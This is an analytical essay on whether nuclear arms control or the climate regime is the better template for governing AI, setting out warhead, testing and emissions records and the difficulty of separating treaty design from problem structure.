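# What the records of nuclear arms control and the climate regime show about choosing a model for governing AI

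## The two regimes and the question of what their records can prove

Nuclear arms control consists of the agreements by which states limit, reduce or ban nuclear weapons and nuclear tests, and the inspections and data exchanges that let them check on one another. States deal with global warming through the climate regime, which consists of the 1992 UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement that grew out of it, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for them. People who want international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often propose one or the other as a model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose nuclear technology as one of four comparisons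 largely because influential people were already proposing to copy its institutions. One of them, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants around the world. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI that looks much like a small IPCC.

A template here is an existing regime whose main design features somebody proposes to copy in another field. People usually argue for or against a template from its record, but that argument skips a step. For example, they favor copying arms control because warhead numbers have fallen a long way since the 1980s, and oppose copying the climate regime because emissions have kept rising since 1992. Identifying the missing step requires some background on both regimes.

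### Nuclear arms control

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Under its first two articles, as Kimball explains in *THE NPT AT 50* (2018), the states that had nuclear weapons agreed not to help others get them, and the rest agreed never to acquire them. IAEA inspectors check that members do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to bombs. The nuclear states also promised to work towards disarmament, although the historian Cameron (2020) points out in *What History Can Teach* that the text obliges them only to pursue such measures, not to conclude any. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and 191 states have joined, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear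 Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Members hold a review conference about every five years. The last three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended in deadlock, as Goodman reported in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists nine that have not: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed the treaty, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed it. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory body still runs a worldwide sensor network, with 293 of a planned 321 stations certified at the end of 2025.

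Almost all the agreements that set numerical limits on arsenals were between two states. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two deals in 1972. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, one restricted defences against missiles. The other froze silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 on the American side and 1,618 on the Soviet side and capped launch tubes on submarines, but it did not limit bombers or warheads. SALT II followed in 1979. The US Senate never voted on it, but both governments said they would keep to its terms, a commitment President Reagan dropped in 1986. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. In July of that year they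 signed START I, which cut each side's long-range forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying at most 6,000 warheads. They finished those cuts in December 2001. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. A short treaty in 2002 lowered the ceiling to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads but had no inspection rules of its own. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile.

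New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* outlines how each side checked the other's compliance. They exchanged databases listing the number, type and location of everything the treaty limited, including how many warheads sat on each missile, and marked every missile with a unique identifier. Inspectors could visit at short notice up to 18 times a year. On ten of those visits they could pick one missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design as long as they could still be counted. Each side monitored the rest by satellite. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5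 February 2026 and has not been replaced. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits.

### The climate regime

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review the published literature and write long assessments every five to seven years, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line, so no government can easily disown it. The panel's first assessment, published in 1990, fed into the talks on the UN climate convention, which opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992. The convention's stated objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases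 in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. It asked industrialised countries to aim at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the target was not binding. Nearly every state joined, and the members have met almost every year since 1995.

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, thirty-seven industrialised countries and the European Community accepted binding targets for greenhouse gas emissions that averaged about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. They filed yearly inventories, which expert teams reviewed, and a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada, far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

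The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledge and review. Each state sets its own target, reports on it, and submits a new one every five years that should go beyond the last. A "global stocktake" compares the sum of the pledges with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. No one can penalise a state for missing its target. The United States has left the agreement twice, in 2020 and again in January 2026. The most recent annual meeting, in Antalya in November 2026, ended without its main political text after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments adopted some smaller decisions but, eleven years after Paris, still could not agree on guidance for what a national pledge should contain, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report for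 the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

### What copying either would mean for AI

To copy arms control, negotiators need something to count. For missiles, they counted launchers and later warheads. For AI, the usual candidate is the specialised computer chip, which several works in Hatz's review treat as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs. States would agree on a ceiling (say, on the computing power anyone may use to train a single model), declare their large data centres, and let foreign inspectors check the declarations against the machines. They would also need an exit clause, since it is hard to picture a great power signing an AI treaty without one. New START let either side leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at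 risk.

An AI regime copied from the climate regime would not need an agreed ceiling. A standing panel would assess what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Each government would write its own plan, covering for example which models it tests before release and what it forbids, and governments would jointly review the plans every few years and press for more. Sixteen companies made similar pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk. Inspected limits give each state some assurance about its rivals but require it to let those rivals in. Self-written pledges require so little that almost everyone can join.

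### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is whether states did what an agreement required. The United States and Russia complied with New START's ceilings because both had got below them by the February 2018 deadline. Effectiveness is how far the agreement changed the outcome compared with what would have happened without it, and states can comply perfectly with a treaty that changes nothing. SALT II's limit of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 270, but the United States was already below the limit and could have built more without violating it. Under Kyoto, Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level, which it met without needing a climate policy because its industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union. An agreement can also be effective without full compliance. A state that promises to cut emissions by 20 percent and cuts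 them by 12 has not complied, but if it would otherwise have cut nothing, the agreement still reduced its emissions by 12 percent.

So judging an agreement's effectiveness requires a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the estimate can't be checked directly. President Kennedy predicted in the 1960s that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. If Kennedy's forecast were a sound counterfactual, the gap would measure what non-proliferation efforts achieved, but he was guessing. Even a good guess would not isolate the effect of the NPT. Cameron describes how American promises to defend allies such as West Germany gave them less reason to want bombs of their own, so those promises account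 for some of the gap.

START I has the same problem. The Soviet Union signed it in July 1991 and ceased to exist that December, so it is hard to know how many missiles a bankrupt Russia would have kept without a treaty. The cuts to short-range weapons that began that autumn offer a hint, because no treaty covered them. President Bush announced in September that the United States would withdraw most of its own, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. The Arms Control Association gives estimates of 5,000 American and 13,000 Soviet or Russian weapons taken out of deployment. This suggests that big cuts can happen without a treaty when both sides want them. It also suggests that inspections are useful, since serious doubts remain about how much of its pledge Russia carried out, and nobody had the right to check.

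The selection effect is the distortion that arises when states join mainly those agreements they would have obeyed anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to sign the NPT, while many of the states that did sign had no weapons programme to abandon, so simply comparing the number of bombs held by members and non-members makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Selection also affects which treaties exist. Cameron argues that the test ban, the NPT and the 1972 SALT agreements served interests that Washington and Moscow already shared, above all in stopping others from upsetting a world the two dominated. Agreements that conflicted with those interests were mostly never written, so they are missing from the record.

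### The question in testable form

Governance design is what negotiators choose, such as limits, inspections, penalties, membership and exit rules. New START's 18 yearly inspections were a design choice. Problem structure is the features negotiators have to accept, such as how much countries give up by restraining themselves, how many actors matter and how easily others can spot cheating. For example, satellites can photograph missile silos, and two countries held nearly all the warheads, while almost every part of every economy emits carbon dioxide.

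If a regime's design caused its results, copying the design should produce similar results for AI. If the structure of the problem caused them, copying the design helps only where AI shares that structure. Vermeer argues that a nuclear-style system may suit AI if the technology poses serious risks, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor.

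Arms control set strict limits on weapons that were unusually easy to count, while the climate regime has ended up with loose pledges on a sprawling problem. Comparing their overall records therefore cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from the rules and how much from the problem. Each regime does contain a little of the other's design, which helps separate the two causes.

| | Nuclear weapons | Greenhouse gases |
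|---|---|---|
| Negotiated limits with outside checking | INF, START I, New START | Kyoto Protocol |
| Self-chosen pledges | The 1991 announcements by Bush and Gorbachev | Paris Agreement |

If design explains the results, the rows should look alike, so Kyoto should have done for its members something like what START I did, and the 1991 pledges should have disappointed. If structure explains them, the columns should look alike. The two explanations also differ on timing. A design explanation implies that results change when the rules do, so American and Russian arsenals should start to grow now that New START has lapsed, although China's build-up would also encourage growth, which makes this test less clear. A structural explanation implies that results follow changes in the world outside the treaty, such as the end of the Cold War or the price of solar panels, whatever rules are in force.

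A mixed answer is perhaps the most likely. Inspection may make a real difference, but only where there is something to inspect and both sides want the limit to hold. Structural conditions also shape a treaty's design before drafting begins. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes progress on US-Soviet agreements as dependent on the state of the wider relationship, and says it sped up only as the Cold War was ending. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, strong treaties are partly a result of favourable conditions, which a country cannot reproduce by copying the treaty.

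### What each kind of evidence can show

Outcome records, meaning counts of warheads, tests and tonnes of greenhouse gas over time, show whether and when these quantities changed. They can rule out some causes, since a treaty cannot have started a decline that began before anyone signed it, but they cannot establish the cause on their own. Treaty counts can also differ from real ones. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although such a bomber can carry 16 to 20, so its total differs from the real number of warheads.

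Statistical studies compare many states or many treaties and adjust for factors such as wealth, alliances and rivalries. They are the main way to correct for the selection effect, and they work to the extent that researchers can measure what made states join. They suit the NPT, which has 191 members, much better than the superpower treaties, which involve two countries and a few treaties.

Archival research comes closest to showing what would have happened without an agreement, because it can sometimes recover what leaders feared and what they planned to do if talks failed. But it covers one case at a time, and the reasons leaders wrote down are not always the reasons they had. Theoretical work, mostly in game theory and political science, predicts which kinds of problem should allow demanding agreements and which should not. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for, but not to measure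 how large any effect was.

Matched comparisons come closest to an experiment because they vary either the problem or the design while holding the other fixed. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, set binding cuts on industrial gases, as Kyoto did, but for a problem with far fewer producers. Kyoto and Paris were two designs for the same problem, but solar power became far cheaper between them, so differences in their results can't be attributed to design alone.

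## The record on warheads and nuclear tests

The nine nuclear-armed states had roughly 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, down from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986. Both estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. Two of them also write the warhead chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, so the two tallies people usually cite are not independent.

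The totals include deployed, reserve and retired warheads. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bomber bases. Reserve warheads are in storage but still belong to the military, and together with the deployed ones they make up the stockpile. Retired warheads have left military service but remain intact until they are dismantled.

| January 2026 | Deployed | Reserve | Stockpile | Retired | Total |
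|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| Other six states | 412 | 613 | 1,025 | 80 | 1,105 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The superpower treaties covered, at most, the warheads on long-range launchers in service, so a country could comply by moving a warhead from a missile to a bunker. No treaty required either side to dismantle warheads, and none limited short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has an estimated 1,794, all in storage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations each tried to negotiate verifiable limits on those weapons and failed. In its last weeks, New START covered about a third of the warheads owned by the United States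 and Russia, and none owned by other countries.

### When the arsenals shrank

The world had 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986. The Soviet stockpile held around 40,000, the US stockpile 23,317, and those of all other states together about a thousand, some 200 of them Chinese. The rest were retired. The world total was probably still above 50,000 when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Kristensen and his SIPRI co-authors put the 2010 total at 22,600, of which Russia had about 12,000, the United States 9,600 and China 240. So about four-fifths of the decline since 1986 came before New START took effect in February 2011. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues complain that officials like to credit current or recent agreements for a reduction that mostly happened in the 1990s.

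The US government has declassified its yearly stockpile figures, so changes in the American arsenal can be dated more closely. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, five years before the first SALT agreements. It later halved, from 22,217 in 1989 to 10,979 in 1994. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I during this decline, but the treaty did not come into force until December 1994. The end of the Cold War is the obvious explanation for the cuts, but START I may also have contributed, since governments sometimes carry out a treaty before they have to.

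The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number of usable warheads has been rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put it about 130 higher than a year before, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) records 2025 as the ninth consecutive year of increase. Part of the latest rise comes from a revised estimate of Russian forces rather than from new weapons, but China, India and North Korea are adding warheads, and Britain raised its ceiling to 260 in 2021. Kristensen and Korda think the number of new warheads each year may soon exceed the number dismantled, which would make the world total grow too.

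These figures are estimates of uneven quality. Outside analysts work from official statements, the missiles and bombers they can observe, and the amount of plutonium and enriched uranium a state has probably made. The United States last published its own stockpile figure in 2024 (3,748 warheads as of September 2023), while Israel does not acknowledge having any. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, which is 200 above SIPRI's estimate, a gap about the size of India's whole arsenal. Official forecasts have not been reliable either. In 2020 the same command expected Russia's stockpile to grow significantly over the decade, mainly in short-range weapons, but the State Department reported in March 2026 that it had so far seen no large-scale increase in them.

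### Compliance with New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not in service. The launcher limit was meant to stop either country from keeping spare launchers that it could quickly load.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, the first data exchange, from February 2011, showed that Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed launchers, and 865 launchers in all. Only the last figure was above its ceiling under the treaty. The United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed launchers, and 1,124 launchers in all. Russia's warhead count rose to nearly 1,800 in 2016 as new missiles entered service, and Russia had to reduce it before the 2018 deadline. Comparing Russia's starting count with the limit therefore understates the cuts it had to make.

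After the deadline both sides stayed within the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) reports a combined 2,813 warheads on 1,168 deployed launchers in March 2021, below the treaty's combined limits of 3,100 and 1,400. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below its limit, according to the Arms Control Association. This was Russia's last declaration, and the United States made its last the following March, declaring 1,419.

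Both governments had suspended the inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia refused to let them restart in 2022. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he cited British and French nuclear weapons and what he called a Western attempt to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the ceilings. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return.

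U.S. assessments made without Russian cooperation give a rough measure of what inspections had contributed. In the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), officials said with high confidence that Russia had done nothing large-scale above the treaty's limits in 2024, but they could not certify that it had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. They wrote that Russia was "probably close" to that limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of it. With satellites and other intelligence, the United States could rule out a large breach but not one of a few warheads.

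The State Department's account of the missing measures explains why. Twice a year each side had declared how many warheads it had at each missile and submarine base, which gave visiting inspectors a figure to check. Each side also reported when a missile went into or out of service, which can change the total by several warheads at once. A country that declares 1,549 could exceed the limit by returning a submarine from long maintenance before taking something else out of service. The department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. It also judged that Russia's non-compliance did not threaten American security.

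In a letter to the secretary of state, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) accused Russia of having "repeatedly and blatantly violated" the treaty. The accusation is fair for the inspection and data rules, which Russia openly stopped following. But for the ceilings, the worst official finding is that Russia may have exceeded them by a few warheads.

### Since the treaty expired

President Trump had told a reporter that Russia's offer to keep to New START's limits for another year sounded like a good idea. But on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Six days later Russian officials said they would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Asked about reports of an informal deal, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said "I know of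 no such agreement", according to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The remaining restraint is a conditional Russian promise that no inspector can check, so it resembles the announcements of 1991 more than a treaty.

Negotiations had not begun by the autumn. The Moscow newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published six months after the expiry, cites a source who said there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in offering new initiatives. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it has no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).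 Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration.

The United States and Russia could each add warheads quickly by reloading missiles that now carry fewer than they can hold. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and up to 400 to its land-based missiles more slowly. Bombers would be the fastest route, since hundreds of their weapons are already stored at the bases. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded all their missiles and bombers to the maximum, which the paper describes as highly unlikely, their deployed forces could nearly double.

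The best available warhead estimates date from January 2026, a month before the treaty expired, so they cannot show whether arsenals have grown since. Growth will also be harder to detect, because Kristensen and Korda relied on treaty declarations to estimate both countries' deployed forces, and those declarations have ended.

China's build-up began while New START was still in force. Its arsenal has grown from about 240 warheads in 2010 to about 620, including some 20 added in the past year. In 2022 the Pentagon predicted that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, which would now require adding around 95 a year. The number of launchers has grown faster than the number of warheads. SIPRI estimates that China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon believes China has put more than 100 missiles into three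 new silo fields. Most Chinese warheads remain in storage, away from the missiles. Beijing refuses to join talks on reductions on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of Russia and the United States, which each have at least eight times as many warheads.

### Nuclear explosions since 1945

Test explosions are easier to count than warheads, because until the 1990s states made little effort to hide most of them and seismometers detected the rest. Eight states have carried out 2,056 tests by the usual count, which treats devices fired together as a single test.

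| Decade | Tests | States testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 7 | United States, Soviet Union |
| 1950s | 291 | the same two and Britain |
| 1960s | 706 | the same three, France and China |
| 1970s | 550 | the same five and India |
| 1980s | 439 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China |
| 1990s | 57 | the same five, India and Pakistan |
| 2000s | 2 | North Korea |
| 2010s | 4 | North Korea |
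| 2020s | none confirmed | |

The 1963 treaty did not make nuclear tests less frequent. More than half of the explosions of the 1960s took place after it came into force. Its three original members kept testing but moved their tests underground, which reduced radioactive fallout.

The large drop in testing came around 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992, and each then observed a voluntary moratorium that it could end at any time. France paused in 1992, resumed in 1995 and set off six more devices before stopping in January 1996. China carried out its forty-fifth and last test that July. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that French and Chinese insistence on final tests strained the negotiations for a complete ban. All five countries had stopped before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty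 opened for signature in September 1996, so the treaty can't have caused the drop by binding them, although they may have stopped partly because they expected it.

Three states have tested nuclear weapons since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and none of them had signed it. India and Pakistan each announced a series of explosions in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017, the last time with a yield of more than 150 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). No signatory has carried out a confirmed nuclear explosion since signing. The treaty may have restrained them, but the record would look the same if the states that wanted to test had simply not signed.

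### How the network detects a test

The treaty's monitoring network uses four kinds of sensor. Of the planned stations, 170 record vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans and 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half of them also test for radioactive gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test. The ground vibrations help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion squeezes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so it produces strong compressional waves and relatively weak shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault and the shear waves are usually stronger. If radioactive gas escapes, it can show that an explosion was nuclear.

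The network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, according to its director, Robert Floyd (quoted in Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). That is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. At known test sites, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests, which may lower the threshold to a few tens of tons or less.

A state can try to muffle a test by decoupling, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that the best result on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons, near the edge of what the network could detect even at a familiar site. The state could not know beforehand exactly how much muffling it would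 get. According to the study, secret tests below 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield designs, and tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help to improve more advanced ones. Some useful tests could therefore go undetected, but a state developing a large new weapon would have trouble keeping its tests small enough to hide.

### A treaty that most states observe and none is fully bound by

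The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because it lacks nine required ratifications, yet nearly every state acts as though it applied. The nuclear powers that signed it have kept to their own testing moratoria, which are political promises. International law also obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before ratifying, unless the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, Putin presented the step as matching the United States, which never ratified. Russia did not withdraw its signature, so both countries now have the same legal status under the treaty.

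The sensors already work because the signatories pay for them in advance, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Members could then ask for a team to search a suspicious site for evidence such as radioactive gas or a fresh cavity. Without inspections, signals too small to interpret from a distance remain unexplained, which matters most for the very small explosions now in dispute.

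### The testing disputes of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of War, which he had instructed, does not test nuclear weapons, and that some people thought he meant missile tests rather than nuclear explosions. Within a week Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian nuclear tests. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

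The accusations concern explosions far smaller than those of the Cold War. The treaty's negotiators understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, notes that this rules out even "hydronuclear" experiments, which release very little nuclear energy. American officials have said for years that Russia breaks this rule. Their case against China is newer. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not call this a violation. According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the department's compliance report of April 2025 again accused Russia and did not mention any Chinese test.

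Then in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. Yeaw later gave the time and a magnitude of about 2.75. A Chinese spokesman called the claim groundless and a pretext for American testing. Floyd confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart, but said they were far too weak to determine the cause from its data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a signal from the region of China's old test site with strong compressional waves, like those from an explosion. It added that earthquakes can look the same when most of the data come from a single good station, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Unless Washington releases better evidence, both the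 charge and the denial remain unproven.

Yeaw said on 17 February that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests of its own, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) reports that officials in Trump's first administration had already debated a test in 2020 as a way to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms talks. Specialists interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) thought full American tests would lead other countries to test as well and help them catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from each new explosion. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief was still describing a resumption of testing as something to prevent.

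Some of the doubt could be reduced without waiting for the treaty. Kimball (2025) proposes that the five long-standing nuclear powers hold technical talks on ways to reassure one another about very small explosions at their former test sites. The United States is meanwhile trying to improve its own detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment in which the country set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test would look like from a distance.

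## The record on greenhouse gas emissions since 1992

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP adds up different gases by converting each one into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over 100 years. Every autumn it compares the emissions countries are heading for with the level their climate goals require.

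Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Compounding those rates backwards from 2025 gives about 54 billion tonnes in 2015 and 35 billion in 1990. The IPCC's sixth assessment, which used different data, put the 1990 figure at 38 billion. By either estimate, the world now emits over 50 percent more than it did in 1990, the baseline year for the convention's first target.

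The growth rate of emissions halved around the time of the Paris Agreement, but the timing depends on how the years are grouped. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that emissions grew 2.2 percent a year in the 2000s. They also report that the 2.3 percent rise in 2024 was more than four times the average yearly rise of the 2010s, which puts that average below 0.6 percent. Half of the 2010s came before governments adopted the agreement in December 2015, so the slowdown probably began before then.

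It is unclear whether emissions have peaked. UNEP's estimate for 2025 has a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, about twelve years of growth at the recent rate. An error that is the same every year would not affect the long-term trend, but it is hard to say much about a single year. In 2025 UNEP put 2024 emissions at 57.7 billion tonnes. A year later it estimated that emissions had fallen by 0.1 to 0.2 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2025, to 58.4 billion. It had therefore raised its 2024 figure by about 0.8 billion tonnes, several times the estimated fall.

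Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of UNEP's summary, shows that CO2 from coal, oil and gas kept rising in 2025, so energy use did not cause the dip. CO2 from land use, such as deforestation, fell by about 0.5 billion tonnes, partly because wildfires burned less than in 2024, an exceptional fire year.

### Carbon dioxide in 2026

In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, projects that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels will be 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. It expects CO2 emissions from land use to rise to 5.1 billion tonnes, mainly because drier weather in Southeast Asia has brought more peat fires. Total CO2 emissions would therefore rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

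Oil accounts for most of the decline in fossil emissions. Oil emissions drop by 1.9 percent, which the researchers see as a short-term response to the energy shock from the Iran conflict, while coal emissions rise by 0.6 percent. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of this year's growth in energy demand. Glen Peters, a researcher at the CICERO climate institute in Norway, cautioned that one year's drop is not a peak unless structural change is driving it.

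The convention's stated objective is to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, and CO2 has clearly not stabilised. Its concentration was about 356 parts per million in 1992, and the project expects it to reach 427.7 in 2026. The concentration rises as long as people emit more CO2 than land and oceans absorb, so holding emissions steady would not be enough to stabilise it.

### Where the rise came from

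Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion. The largest emitters have diverged, according to the Global Carbon Project's projections for 2026.

| | Projected change in fossil CO2, 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.9% | 32% of the world total; little growth in the two years before |
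| United States | −1.3% | Coal use falling back after a jump in 2025 |
| India | +4.4% | Average growth of 3.5% a year over the past decade |
| European Union | −1.5% | |
| Japan | −1.0% | |
| Rest of the world | −0.7% | Mostly less oil, because of high prices and short supply |

The EU, which had binding targets under Kyoto, has falling emissions. India, which had none, has the fastest growth in the table. But Kyoto exempted poor countries with growing economies, so this pattern cannot separate the effect of targets from the effect of countries' circumstances. China also does not fit the pattern. It never had a Kyoto target, yet half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles are avoided there, and UNEP's 2025 projections had Chinese emissions peaking that year.

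American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. According to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), UNEP attributed this to higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power. The Global Carbon Project attributes the coal rebound to expensive natural gas and cold weather, which would explain why it expects a fall in 2026.

### Kyoto's first period

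Kyoto's emissions targets for 2008 to 2012 varied by participant. The fifteen countries then in the EU agreed to a joint cut of 8 percent from 1990 levels, and Japan agreed to a cut of 6 percent. Iceland could emit 10 percent more than in 1990. The United States would have had to cut its emissions by 7 percent if it had ratified.

Each country with a target received one allowance for every tonne of emissions its target permitted, and at the end of the period it had to hand in one allowance for every tonne it had emitted. If it ran short, it could buy spare allowances from another country with a target, or credits from projects that reduced emissions abroad, many of them in developing countries.

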